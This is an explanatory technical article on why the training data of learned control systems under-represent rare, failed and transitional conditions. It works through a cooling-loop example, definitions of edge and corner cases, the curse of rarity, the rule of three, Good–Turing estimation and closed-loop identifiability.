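# Edge cases, transitions and failure conditions in the training data of learned control systems

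## What is a learned controller, and what conditions can it meet?

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it near a desired state. Cruise control does this for a car's speed, and a thermostat does it for a room's temperature. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions, usually after working out equations for the process. In a learned control system, the rule or the equations come from data, which can be records of past operation, the actions of a skilled operator, or trial and error in a simulator. This helps most when nobody has good equations for the process. But a learned controller's performance is limited by its data, and because machines run normally most of the time, the data contain little about breakdowns, extremes and transitions between operating modes.

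### A cooling loop with one pump

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a factory, a vehicle or a power grid. In a cooling loop, for example, a pump pushes coolant past a heat source and then through a heat exchanger, which removes the heat before the coolant returns to the pump. The state of a plant is the set of quantities that, together with later inputs and disturbances, determine its future behavior. In the cooling loop, these are temperatures at many points, flow rates and pressures. The control input is whatever the controller can change, here the speed of the pump. Feedback means that the input depends on measurements of the plant, so the controller can speed up the pump when the coolant gets too warm, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

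A simplified loop needs only one number for its state. Let x be the coolant's temperature above its set point (the temperature the operators want), and let u be the extra pump speed, over and above the speed that holds the set point under the usual heat load. From one time step to the next,

x(next) = a·x − b·u

Here a is the share of the excess temperature that remains after one step if the pump's speed does not change, and b is the number of degrees that one unit of extra speed removes. The controller applies the rule

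u = K·x

where K, the gain, is the extra speed per degree. Coolant above the set point makes the pump speed up, and coolant below it (a negative x) makes the pump slow down. Learning this controller means getting K from data, either directly or by estimating a and b first.

Now suppose the pump trips, meaning it shuts off automatically. The coolant keeps moving by natural circulation, because gravity acts on the difference in density between warm and cool fluid. Commands for extra pump speed no longer have any effect, and the flow now depends on the temperatures, so the old a and b no longer describe the loop. The trip has moved the loop into a different operating regime, which is a range of conditions in which the plant follows the same dynamics.

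*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation* (Montana, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes a controller for this second regime. The example is a submarine reactor, where losing a coolant pump can force a shutdown, though natural circulation might allow limited power instead. The simulated loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor. There is no pump to control, so the controller switches heaters on and off. Tilting the vessel changes the flow in each leg and, without control, can push the temperature past its limit.

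This controller receives seven numbers, not the full state of the loop. They are the vessel's angle and the temperature of each leg now and at the two previous time steps, which together indicate how fast the temperature is changing. These numbers are strictly an observation, although Montana and colleagues, like many writers on the subject, call them the state for short. The difference matters once a sensor goes wrong, because the observation then no longer matches the state.

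### Ways of learning, and what counts as training data

The method closest to traditional engineering is to fit a model of the plant to records and then design the controller from the model. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes modelling and controller design from data as the main focus of the research area called data-driven control. Each training example for the cooling loop consists of a temperature, a pump speed, and the temperature one step later. A fitting procedure picks the a and b that best predict the later temperatures, and a standard calculation then gives K. The pump speed must vary enough in the records to reveal its effect, a condition engineers call excitation. Without excitation, b may not be identifiable, meaning the data cannot determine its value.

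A controller can also learn to imitate an operator. The training data then pair each observation with the action the operator took, and this is ordinary supervised learning. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes supervised learning as adjusting a model's parameters to reduce the difference between its output and labelled data. Here, the label is the operator's action. Nobody has to estimate a or b. But if no pump tripped during the recorded shifts, the data contain no example of how a good operator responds to a trip.

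In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its rule to collect more reward over time. Montana and colleagues set the reward at each step to the number of heaters switched on, minus a fixed penalty if the temperature had reached its limit. This encouraged the controller to run hot but discouraged overheating more strongly. They used a standard algorithm with two neural networks, a critic that estimates the future reward from each state and an actor that chooses the actions. Training shifts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic had predicted. They trained the controller in a simulator because trial and error on a real reactor could damage it.

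Reinforcement learning can instead use stored records of states, actions, rewards and next states, without new trials. It then depends on the records much as imitation does, though it can favour recorded actions that worked well over those that were merely common. Machine learning researchers usually use "offline reinforcement learning" to mean learning from stored records alone, but Montana and colleagues use "offline" for training in a simulator, and EASA uses it for any model whose parameters stay frozen once development ends.

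A controller that learns in a simulator trains on simulated experience instead of collected data, and the simulator's settings limit that experience. Montana and colleagues drew a random starting temperature and a random angle for each episode. Choosing the ranges for these values limits what the controller experiences, just as choosing which years of plant logs to use would. The simulator's equations also limit this experience, because a fault that they cannot represent will never occur in training.

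Even noise added to the sensors can change the conditions a controller meets in training. One version of the submarine controller trained with temperature errors of up to 1 K, chosen at each step to make the best action look uncertain. Its actions varied more than those of versions trained without errors or with random ones, and the researchers say this led it to visit a larger range of states.

The finished controller produces an action for every state, including states it never visited in training. Montana and colleagues mapped the learned rule and found that it turned on all the heaters when the two legs differed greatly in temperature. The physics of the simulated loop prevents such differences, so this behavior had never reduced the reward. They call it arguably harmless, which is fair as long as the real loop has the same physics.

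### Normal, abnormal, failed and extreme conditions

A condition is normal if the equipment works and the plant runs as its operators intend. It is abnormal if the equipment works but the plant is not running as intended, for example under an unusually high heat load. In a failed condition, a component is broken or missing. EASA's definition of failure includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so a sensor that gives wrong readings counts as failed.

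Extreme conditions can occur in any of these classes. A condition is extreme if the load, the weather or another variable is outside the range normally recorded. A heat wave that warms the river water feeding the heat exchanger can be extreme even when everything works as it should. If a pump trips on the hottest day on record, the condition is both failed and extreme.

Failures and regime changes can occur independently. A stuck thermometer is a failure that leaves the coolant's dynamics unchanged, while starting the loop from cold changes the dynamics with nothing broken. A transition region is the conditions and period of time in which a plant passes from one regime to another. After a pump trip, for example, the rotor coasts down, the flow drops, and density differences gradually replace the pump in driving the coolant.

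Under these definitions, start-up is both normal operation and a transition. It is normal because the operators intend it and the equipment works, even though a plant may go through it only a few times a year. The coolant is cold, the pump speeds up from rest and the heat load climbs from zero, so the readings look nothing like those of steady running. A data set of steady running therefore covers less than a data set of normal operation.

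Shutdowns fall under different conditions depending on their cause. A planned shutdown is normal. An emergency shutdown because the heat load has climbed too high is abnormal, and one that follows the loss of a pump combines a failed condition with a transition. A plant log may record all of them as "shutdown", so anyone who sorts records by condition also needs to know the cause of each event.

A slowly degrading sensor is hard to fit into these definitions. Suppose the loop's thermometer drifts low by a tenth of a degree a month. Nobody would call it failed after one month, but after two years it reads 2.4 degrees low, so the pump runs too slowly and the coolant stays warmer than it should. The thermometer stopped doing its job somewhere in between, but no event marks the date. The only workable answer is for engineers to choose a tolerance, count drift within it as normal, and treat anything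 beyond it as a failure. Even then, they cannot tell from the logged temperature alone when the drift exceeded the tolerance, because the log holds the drifted readings.

The developers decide which of these conditions the controller should handle. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which they declare the system fit to run. EASA asks for one domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component, called the operational design domain, which gives a range and a distribution for each parameter. The domain of the whole system includes "normal, non-normal, and emergency conditions", so a pump trip can fall within it even though it is a failure. If the learned controller has to handle the trip, its data must provide coverage of it, meaning that they contain the relevant states, actions and faults. Otherwise, a fallback such as a simpler controller, a safe stop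 or a human operator has to take over.

A domain can also have too few parameters. EASA uses "novelty" for data that fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if the developers had included some missing parameter. For example, if developers described the submarine loop's domain by temperature and heat load alone, they would treat an upright vessel and a steeply tilted one as the same condition.

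### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Researchers define terms for rare conditions inconsistently. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no unified definition of "edge case" in their field, and report that researchers often use it interchangeably with "corner case". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, defines corner cases as inputs that make the AI behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) treats edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundary of the operating domain.

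*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that still "needs specific design attention" if the system is to deal with it safely. A corner case is a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It is an edge case only if the combination is rare and affects the system in a new way. Once engineers have found and handled an edge case, it stops being one.

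In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defined edge cases by the training data rather than the design. By this definition, an edge case is anything those data lack or under-represent, however ordinary it may seem to a person. His examples include heavy parkas in summer and ice cream trucks in winter.

EASA defines edge and corner cases by rarity alone. In an edge case, one parameter of the domain takes a value that seldom occurs, and in a corner case, at least two parameters do so together. If the combination is not part of the system's intended function, it is an "infeasible corner case" and lies outside the domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of an aircraft at zero speed and an altitude of 15,000 feet, where there are no runways.

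Applied to the cooling loop, the definitions give different answers:

| Condition | Koopman, Kane and Black | Koopman, later essay | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pump trip, rare in service and in the data, for which engineers have designed and tested a response | No longer an edge case | Edge case | Edge case, if the pump's status is a parameter of the domain |
| Warm river water with a high heat load, each common, but rare together and missing from the data | Corner case; an edge case only if the combination has a new effect | Edge case | Neither |
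| Winter running, common in service but missing from the data | Unclear: not rare, but may expose a defect | Edge case | Not an edge case; the data set is incomplete |

The most serious disagreement is over the warm river. Read literally, EASA's definition of a corner case requires each value to be rare on its own, so a new combination of common values counts as ordinary data. Koopman regards such combinations as a large part of the problem. Any adequate driving dataset includes stop signs, poles and pedestrians, but a car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a signpost than to a construction worker holding up a stop sign.

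The definitions also differ on whether an edge case can stop being one. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) is close to Koopman. It defines a corner case relative to the training set, so a data point stops being a corner case once it is added to the set. Under EASA's definition, a rare value remains an edge case however well the system handles it. A developer's claim to have eliminated most edge cases could therefore be true under one definition and meaningless under another.

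EASA's approach is practical because engineers can count rare values before any controller exists, while it is much harder to know in advance whether a condition will defeat a particular controller. But a count of rare values is little guide to danger. For safety, the 2019 definition of an edge case seems the better starting point, as a rare condition that needs design attention because the system may handle it wrongly. "Corner case" can then keep its narrower meaning of a combination. EASA's wording may change, since the 2024 paper excludes reinforcement learning and EASA (2026) has released for comment a proposed new issue that includes it.

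"Long tail", or "heavy tail", describes a distribution with a huge number of rare conditions, each very unlikely but together too frequent to ignore. Koopman compares collecting driving data to buying lottery tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a sample of a million tickets has only about a 1 in 290 chance of containing the prize, even though the prize is part of the distribution. Out-of-distribution data, by contrast, come from conditions unlike those behind the training set, such as rain for a car trained only on sunny days.

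Koopman, Kane and Black point out that if the tail is heavy enough, fixing edge cases one at a time may barely improve safety, because so many remain. They were considering open roads. A cooling loop has a known set of parts and restricted access, so its tail is probably shorter, but it may still not be short.

The word "edge" can also be misleading, because a condition missing from the training data can lie between conditions that the data covers. Koopman draws two clusters of training data, one from dry roads and one from wet. A damp road after rain lies between them. It is not an extreme condition, but a system with no data on damp roads may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A cooling loop is in a similar position when its pump coasts down after a trip. The flow lies between its pumped value and its natural-circulation value, well inside the range of any data set that contains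 both regimes, but neither regime's equations describe what the coolant will do next.

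## Why do training data leave out abnormal and failed conditions?

The simplest reason is that equipment seldom fails. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, found that plant sensors produce huge amounts of data, mostly from normal operation. Equipment failures are infrequent in these data, and near misses are very rare even when plants pool their reports internationally. Protection systems, operators and data cleaning also keep abnormal conditions out of the record, and faults are often too costly or dangerous to produce on purpose.

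### How little one fault weighs

Suppose the cooling loop's log has one sample per second for ten years, or about 315 million samples. The pump trips once in that time, and the operators restart it after ten minutes. The fault accounts for 600 samples, or 1.9 per million.

Most training procedures minimise an average error, so a condition counts in proportion to its share of the samples. Let the squared error of the model's temperature predictions be 1 in normal operation and 1,000 during the trip, which means that the predictions are about 32 times as far off. The average is then

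0.9999981 × 1 + 0.0000019 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0019

The trip raises the average error by only 0.19%, so during training, a change that cuts the normal error by 0.2% lowers the average more than one that predicts the trip perfectly.

Test scores are no better at revealing the problem. If the engineers hold back one of the ten years for testing, the test year has a nine in ten chance of containing no trip. If it does contain the trip, the training data have none, yet the average test error rises by only 1.9%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation between years. If they shuffle the samples before splitting them, the training and test sets both contain samples from the same trip, so the test cannot measure how the model would handle a different trip.

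Driving data can be just as lopsided. *FlowDrive* (2025) trains a route planner on nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving. It reports that in a sample of a million scenarios, about 350,000 show a simple stationary car and about one shows a lane change with another vehicle ahead. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in the actions of expert drivers, which are mostly straight driving and rarely emergency braking.

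Engineers have a good reason to match the proportions of conditions expected in operation, because a test set in those proportions gives a fair estimate of average performance in service. But matching them also makes faults as scarce in the data as they are in service, as Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) points out. Developers can oversample the rare cases, though repeating 600 samples from one trip adds no information about how other trips unfold.

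### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain some. A neural network learns in small steps. Each step uses a batch of samples to estimate how changing each parameter would affect the error on the whole data set (the gradient), then adjusts the parameters. If few samples are informative, most batches contain none of them. With random batches of 1,000 from the cooling loop's log, only about one in 530 would include any part of the pump trip.

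Their theorem compares two estimates of the gradient. The first averages over every sample in the batch, while the second sets the contribution of each normal sample to zero. If ρ is the share of rare samples, then under two conditions the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. For events that make up one sample in a million, the ratio is at least a million. Making an event ten times rarer multiplies this minimum ratio by ten, which Liu and Feng call exponential growth because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

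The result depends on two conditions. First, the contributions of normal samples must average to zero. This is plausible in Liu and Feng's example, where a model learns to drive the other cars in a test aggressively and can learn nothing from uneventful traffic. It is less plausible for a controller that must also learn to run a cooling loop on ordinary days. Second, rare and normal samples must have gradients of the same typical size, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. As the network gets better at predicting normal operation, the gradients from normal samples shrink, so the gradient from a badly predicted fault becomes relatively larger. Liu and Feng say that neither condition is strictly required in practice. The increase in a real controller is still unlikely to be exactly a millionfold, though the direction of the effect seems right.

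They also report that methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one. The ratio in the cooling loop's log is about 526,000 to one.

Koopman was concerned that the tail contains a huge number of different rare conditions. Liu and Feng think the shape of the tail is not essential, because rarity in a complex environment is enough to cause the difficulty. They add that the problem grows as safety improves, since a safer vehicle has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, explains that training needs near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash, as well as crashes. Crashes alone provide examples of what to penalise but not of what to reward.

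In 2024 Liu and Feng wrote that no vehicle able to drive itself without human supervision, even within a limited domain, was commercially available. But by the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. So the rarity of abnormal conditions has not prevented a driverless service from becoming much safer than human drivers. However, analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

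Waymo counts the 95% reduction as 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had only about three such crashes in all those miles. That leaves very little direct evidence about severe crashes.

Researchers still treat the shortage as unsolved. *RCG* (2025) describes critical interactions as sparse or entirely missing from large driving datasets, and Zeng and Dong's *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also calls them sparse. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (September 2026) presents the curse of rarity as a major obstacle to full autonomy. Researchers who propose ways to generate dangerous scenarios, as in *RCG* and *Collision Snapshot*, have an obvious reason to stress the shortage, but the nuPlan counts suggest that it is real.

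### Records that stop early or show another controller

Longer logging can capture more rare conditions, but it is unlikely to capture the most dangerous states, because protection systems stop the plant before it reaches them. Suppose the cooling loop shuts off its heat source whenever the coolant is 15 degrees above the set point. The log will then contain almost nothing above that limit, however many years it covers.

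Fusion research has a well-documented example of this problem. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the confinement suddenly fails and the plasma's energy goes into the walls within milliseconds. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, in which disruptions occurred in roughly 3–4% of routine plasma pulses, a high rate compared with most equipment failures. With 50 to 100 milliseconds of warning, a control system can shut the plasma down gently before damage occurs.

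When an alarm shuts down a fusion plasma early, the record ends before any disruption. The record may show the plasma becoming unstable, but not what would have happened without the shutdown. It also cannot show whether the alarm was correct, because a false alarm ends the pulse in the same way. As protection improves, researchers get fewer complete records of disruptions to use in improving it further.

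People can also take over before an automatic controller gets into serious trouble. In automated driving, a disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automated system hands control to the human driver. The 2022 version of Liu and Feng's paper cites California's figures for 2021, which work out at about one disengagement per 50,000 miles. After the handover, the log records the driver's actions and how the traffic responded. These data are useful for training a controller to imitate people, but they do not show whether the automated system would have crashed or recovered.

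During an upset in a plant, an operator might put the pump in manual mode and reduce the heat load, whereas the automatic controller would have raised the pump speed. If the log does not record the mode, anyone studying it will mistake the operator's decisions for the automatic controller's. If the mode is recorded, engineers who want clean examples of automatic control may delete the manual periods, which also removes the upset from the training data.

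### Data that engineers remove or cannot label

Data cleaning is meant to remove transmission errors and impossible readings, but a filter cannot always distinguish these from accurate readings taken during a fault. Suppose the coolant's temperature normally has a standard deviation of half a degree, and the engineers drop every reading more than four standard deviations, or two degrees, from the mean. If the coolant runs ten degrees hot for most of the pump trip, the filter deletes most of the readings from the only fault in the log.

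Researchers may also deliberately remove start-ups, shutdowns and other transitions. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used a public dataset from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They discarded every record marked as transient, following the dataset's documentation. This makes sense for a program that identifies activities, but the discarded records could be the most useful ones for a controller that must handle changes between operating regimes.

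Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) prepared the data for a disruption predictor in a way that had similar effects, as described in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*. They took their normal examples from the steady middle part of the pulses and from the period just before a pulse ended without a disruption, so none came from start-up. When a sensor channel was faulty, they reconstructed its signal by interpolation. Both choices are reasonable for studying disruptions, but a model prepared this way is trained on repaired signals where the sensors had failed.

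Some faults are in the data, but nobody can find them. Håkansson and Blackett note that a plant's process readings may carry no information about the condition of its equipment, while the classified failure reports are kept in a separate database. Much nuclear data is scattered across tools and databases like this, even within a single plant. To use a pump trip as a labelled example, someone has to match the failure report to the right minutes of sensor data. This is harder for a fault with no clear start, such as the slowly drifting thermometer. Without labels, engineers may not know how many faults their data contain.

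### Faults that nobody can safely produce

Many faults are hard to reproduce on purpose, so engineers cannot easily add them to the training data. Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues (2014) faced this problem with a lightweight robot arm in *Model-free robot anomaly detection*. Deliberately breaking a part does not reproduce the effects of wear, and the same fault can look different depending on the robot's position, load and movement. There are too many combinations to stage them all, so they trained their detector on valid operation and treated departures from it as suspicious.

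In other cases, the fault is easy to cause but too destructive to cause on purpose. Researchers often tolerate disruptions in today's tokamaks when exploring the machines' limits, but a disruption could cause structural damage to ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France. Liu, Xue and colleagues report that ITER's disruption rate must stay below 1% at full power. ITER will begin with no experimental data of its own, and its operators must then avoid the disruptions that a predictor would learn from.

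Liu, Xue and colleagues tested how well records from one machine could replace missing records from another. They trained a predictor on data from EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and applied it to 1,596 pulses on J-TEXT, a smaller one. Its rate of accurate early warnings was 50%. Adding simulated J-TEXT signals, adjusted to look more like real measurements, raised the rate to 57%, still far below what a machine like ITER would need.

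Nuclear researchers rely heavily on simulation too. In an earlier survey that Håkansson and Blackett analysed, 67% of the applications used simulated data.

### Estimating how much the record has missed

An absence of failures still says something about how often they occur. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

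p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence limit on its probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which they addressed to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their operations. If a cooling loop has started up 120 times without a pump trip, the probability of a trip per start-up could still be as high as 2.5%.

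Sampling more often does not tighten the limit. If the log's 315 million one-second samples contain no trips, the limit is 3/315,000,000 per second, or about 0.3 per year. Counting the same ten years in hours or days gives practically the same yearly rate. Ten years without a trip are therefore compatible with one trip every three years or so. The rule also assumes a constant probability, which is doubtful for a pump that is wearing out.

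For very rare events, the rule requires a very large amount of data. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at roughly one per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few, even if there had been no deaths. Engineers can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to collect data. To have a 95% chance of recording a condition that occurs in one start-up in 10,000, they need about 30,000 start-ups. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to a whole set of categories, to estimate how many traffic scenarios a dataset needs before it is likely to contain every category above a chosen frequency.

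An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can cause problems when people use them in later calculations. Suppose an engineer lists 20 possible faults, none of which has occurred in ten years, and assigns each the limit of 0.3 per year. The limits add up to six faults a year, although the loop has had none. The paper recommends combining the data with other information, which for a pump could include the manufacturer's failure records.

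The rule of three needs a named event. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, addresses events that nobody has thought of. It estimates what *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing probability mass, meaning the chance that the next observation belongs to a category absent from the data. The estimate is

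missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. The reasoning is that an observation in a category of its own would have been a surprise if it had come last. If the order is random, the share of such observations estimates the chance that the next one will be a surprise.

Suppose the plant has logged 200 alarms, and 12 of them each have a cause that appears only once in the log. The estimated chance that the next alarm has a new cause is 12/200, or 6%. With so few alarms, this estimate is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at just over 0.6/n, which for 200 alarms corresponds to an error of about 5.5 percentage points. The estimate also includes harmless new causes. For this reason, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimated chance of any new behaviour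 as an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose an error, when testing has exposed none so far.

Good–Turing estimation assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, but consecutive samples from a plant are far from independent. A single pump trip supplies 600 samples, so it does not count as a category seen once. The estimate can therefore fall to zero even though the log contains only one trip. Engineers should count events rather than samples, as in the alarm example.

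How much a dataset appears to leave out also depends on how researchers define the categories. Pal and colleagues began with 14 activities and divided them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which produced 78 observed states. When they divided the activities even more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five samples. They calculated this from the observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, so the figure mainly measures how thinly the data are spread. With coarser categories, the same data would have looked much more complete.

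Both methods also require that the data are missing by chance. If a filter deleted every shutdown, or a protection system stopped every run at 15 degrees, the remaining log may look thoroughly sampled and yield a small missing mass. That figure covers only the conditions that can get into the log, so it leaves out the states above 15 degrees, which the coolant may reach if the protection system fails.

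## Why can a controller not infer the missing conditions from normal operation?

A good enough model of normal operation can sometimes predict a pump trip or a stuck sensor too, because coolant obeys the same physics in every condition. It fails if the model cannot represent the condition at all, or if normal data do not determine the parameter values that govern it. Engineers may say in both cases that the model "lacks the parameters", but the two problems need different remedies.

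### Two ways to lack a parameter

The simple model of the cooling loop, x(next) = a·x − b·u, has no variable for whether the pump is running. It has one value of a and one of b, and no single pair describes both a running pump and a tripped one. Adding data from trips would not fix this. Fitting would produce a compromise between the two regimes, and trips are so rare that the compromise would be almost the same as the model of normal operation. The controller may also lack an action it needs. If the right response to a trip is to cut the heat load, a controller that can change only the pump speed will never make that response, however many trips it trains on. In these cases the engineers have to redesign the system by adding a sensor, an actuator or a term in the equation.

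Suppose they add the missing input. Let p be 0 while the pump runs and 1 after a trip, and let the model be

x(next) = a·x − b·u + c·p

where c is the number of degrees that the trip adds at each step. (A realistic model would also let a trip change a and b, and the same difficulty would arise for every number added.) The model can now represent a trip. But in a log without trips p is always 0, so c·p is 0 whatever c may be, and every value of c fits the data equally well.

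The value that c ends up with depends on the training procedure. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. For one sample, the derivative of the squared error with respect to c is

−2 · (prediction error) · p

This is zero for every sample in the log, so c never moves from its starting value. The finished model predicts that a trip has no effect if c started at zero, or a random effect if c started at a random number, as neural network weights usually do. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which moves an unused weight towards zero and the predicted effect with it.

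Reversing the code, so that p is 1 while the pump runs, does not help. The term c·p then adds the same amount to every prediction, and if the model also has a constant term, the data determine only the sum of the two. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a similar situation on networks learning a linear function. When they held one input constant during training, the networks made much larger errors outside the training data than when the inputs varied in all directions.

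### How feedback hides the effect of the pump

A parameter can remain undetermined even if its input varies all the time. The pump's speed goes up and down throughout the log, but the controller sets it based on the temperature, so the two always change together.

Let a = 1.1 and b = 0.5. Because a is greater than 1, an excess of temperature grows by 10% per step unless the pump speeds up, which could happen if the heat source gives off more heat as it warms. With a gain of K = 1.2, the controller keeps this under control:

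x(next) = 1.1·x − 0.5·(1.2·x) = 0.5·x

The excess halves at each step. Now take a model with a = 0.8 and b = 0.25:

x(next) = 0.8·x − 0.25·(1.2·x) = 0.5·x

This model fits the log perfectly, although its values for a and b are both wrong. The data determine only a − 1.2·b, so every pair of values that makes this expression equal 0.5 fits equally well.

The error appears once pump speed stops responding to temperature. Suppose a fault freezes the pump at its usual speed, so u = 0. If the coolant starts 1 degree above the set point, the true excess after ten steps is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59 degrees, and still rising. The wrong model predicts 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11 degrees. Engineers who relied on this prediction might decide that the loop needs no backup for this fault.

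| Condition | True loop (a = 1.1, b = 0.5) | Wrong model (a = 0.8, b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded operation, K = 1.2 | Excess halves each step | Excess halves each step |
| Pump frozen at its usual speed | Excess grows by 10% each step | Excess shrinks by 20% each step |
| Gain raised to K = 5 | Temperature swings above and below the set point, 40% further each step | Swings die out, shrinking by 55% each step |

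Neither a longer log nor random disturbances would show which pair is correct. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, analyzes the same kind of loop with a random disturbance at every step and still finds infinitely many pairs that fit the data equally well.

There are two standard remedies. Engineers can add an outside signal to the pump speed, such as small deliberate changes that do not depend on the temperature. They can also run the loop with two different gains. If the loop runs part of the time with K = 1.2 and part with K = 1.6, the data give two equations:

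a − 1.2·b = 0.5
a − 1.6·b = 0.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4·b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.1. In *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* (1974), Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström showed that switching between linear controllers can always make a plant as identifiable as it would be without feedback. The number of controllers needed depends only on the number of inputs and outputs.

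Data from a single fixed controller are sometimes enough to identify the plant. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for plants with one input and one output. For example, if the cooling controller also responded to the previous temperature, the pump speed would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current temperature, and random disturbances could make it possible to determine a and b.

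Ordinary operation can also break the fixed ratio by accident, when the pump reaches its maximum speed or an operator switches it to manual. Engineers who delete the manual periods to clean the data may lose the only records that separate a from b.

### How much the input has to vary

Control engineers call an input persistently exciting of order L if no fixed linear relation holds for every run of L consecutive values in the record. In the feedback example, if the coolant starts 1 degree too warm, the extra pump speeds are 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and so on. Each value is half the one before, which is a fixed linear relation, so the input is not persistently exciting of order 2.

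*A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) proves the main theorem on the subject, now known as Willems' fundamental lemma. The lemma applies to linear plants whose equations do not change over time and which are controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. Let n be the number of quantities in the plant's state. If the recorded input is varied enough, or formally, persistently exciting of order L + n, then every stretch of L steps that the plant could produce is a weighted sum of stretches in the record. One such recording is therefore enough to determine the plant's behavior completely.

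Determining a and b takes excitation of order n + 1, which is 2 for the cooling loop. Three steps can be enough. Suppose the coolant starts 1 degree above the set point and the engineers apply no extra pump speed in the first step, one unit in the second and none in the third. The excess goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 0.71, then to 0.781. The first step shows that a = 1.1. Without extra speed, the second step would have ended at 1.21, so the pump removed 0.5 degrees, which is b. Real measurements contain noise, so a real test has to be longer or use larger changes, but three informative steps still provide more information about b than ten years of operation under one fixed gain.

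Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that no condition weaker than persistent excitation is enough if the same input has to work for every controllable linear plant with a given number of states. A particular plant may need less, but engineers who choose their test signal in advance, without knowing the plant, cannot safely rely on a weaker condition. They can use a shorter test if they choose each input after seeing the previous output.

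However varied the input is, the data describe only the regime in which the plant is running, so changing the pump's speed while it was running could not have revealed the dynamics after a trip. Researchers have extended the lemma to plants that switch between regimes and to some nonlinear plants, but these extensions do not make a test of one regime a test of another.

### Controlling a plant without identifying it

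Engineers may not need to know a and b to design a controller that works. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the fundamental lemma led researchers to ask whether persistent excitation is necessary to design controllers from data. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) found that the answer depends on the task.

One method is to consider every plant that could have produced the data. The data are informative for a property, such as stability, if all of those plants have it. They are informative for control if a single controller works on all of those plants. The controller has to work on all of them because the data do not show which one is real.

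In the feedback example, the possible plants are all the pairs with a − 1.2·b = 0.5. Applying a gain K to any of them gives

x(next) = (0.5 + (1.2 − K)·b)·x

If K = 1.2, the term with b disappears and the excess halves on every possible plant. With any other gain, the loop is unstable for some value of b that the data do not rule out. The data are therefore enough to guarantee that a controller works only if it is the one that was already running. A controller that learns by imitation can copy it, and the copy will work as long as the recorded conditions last.

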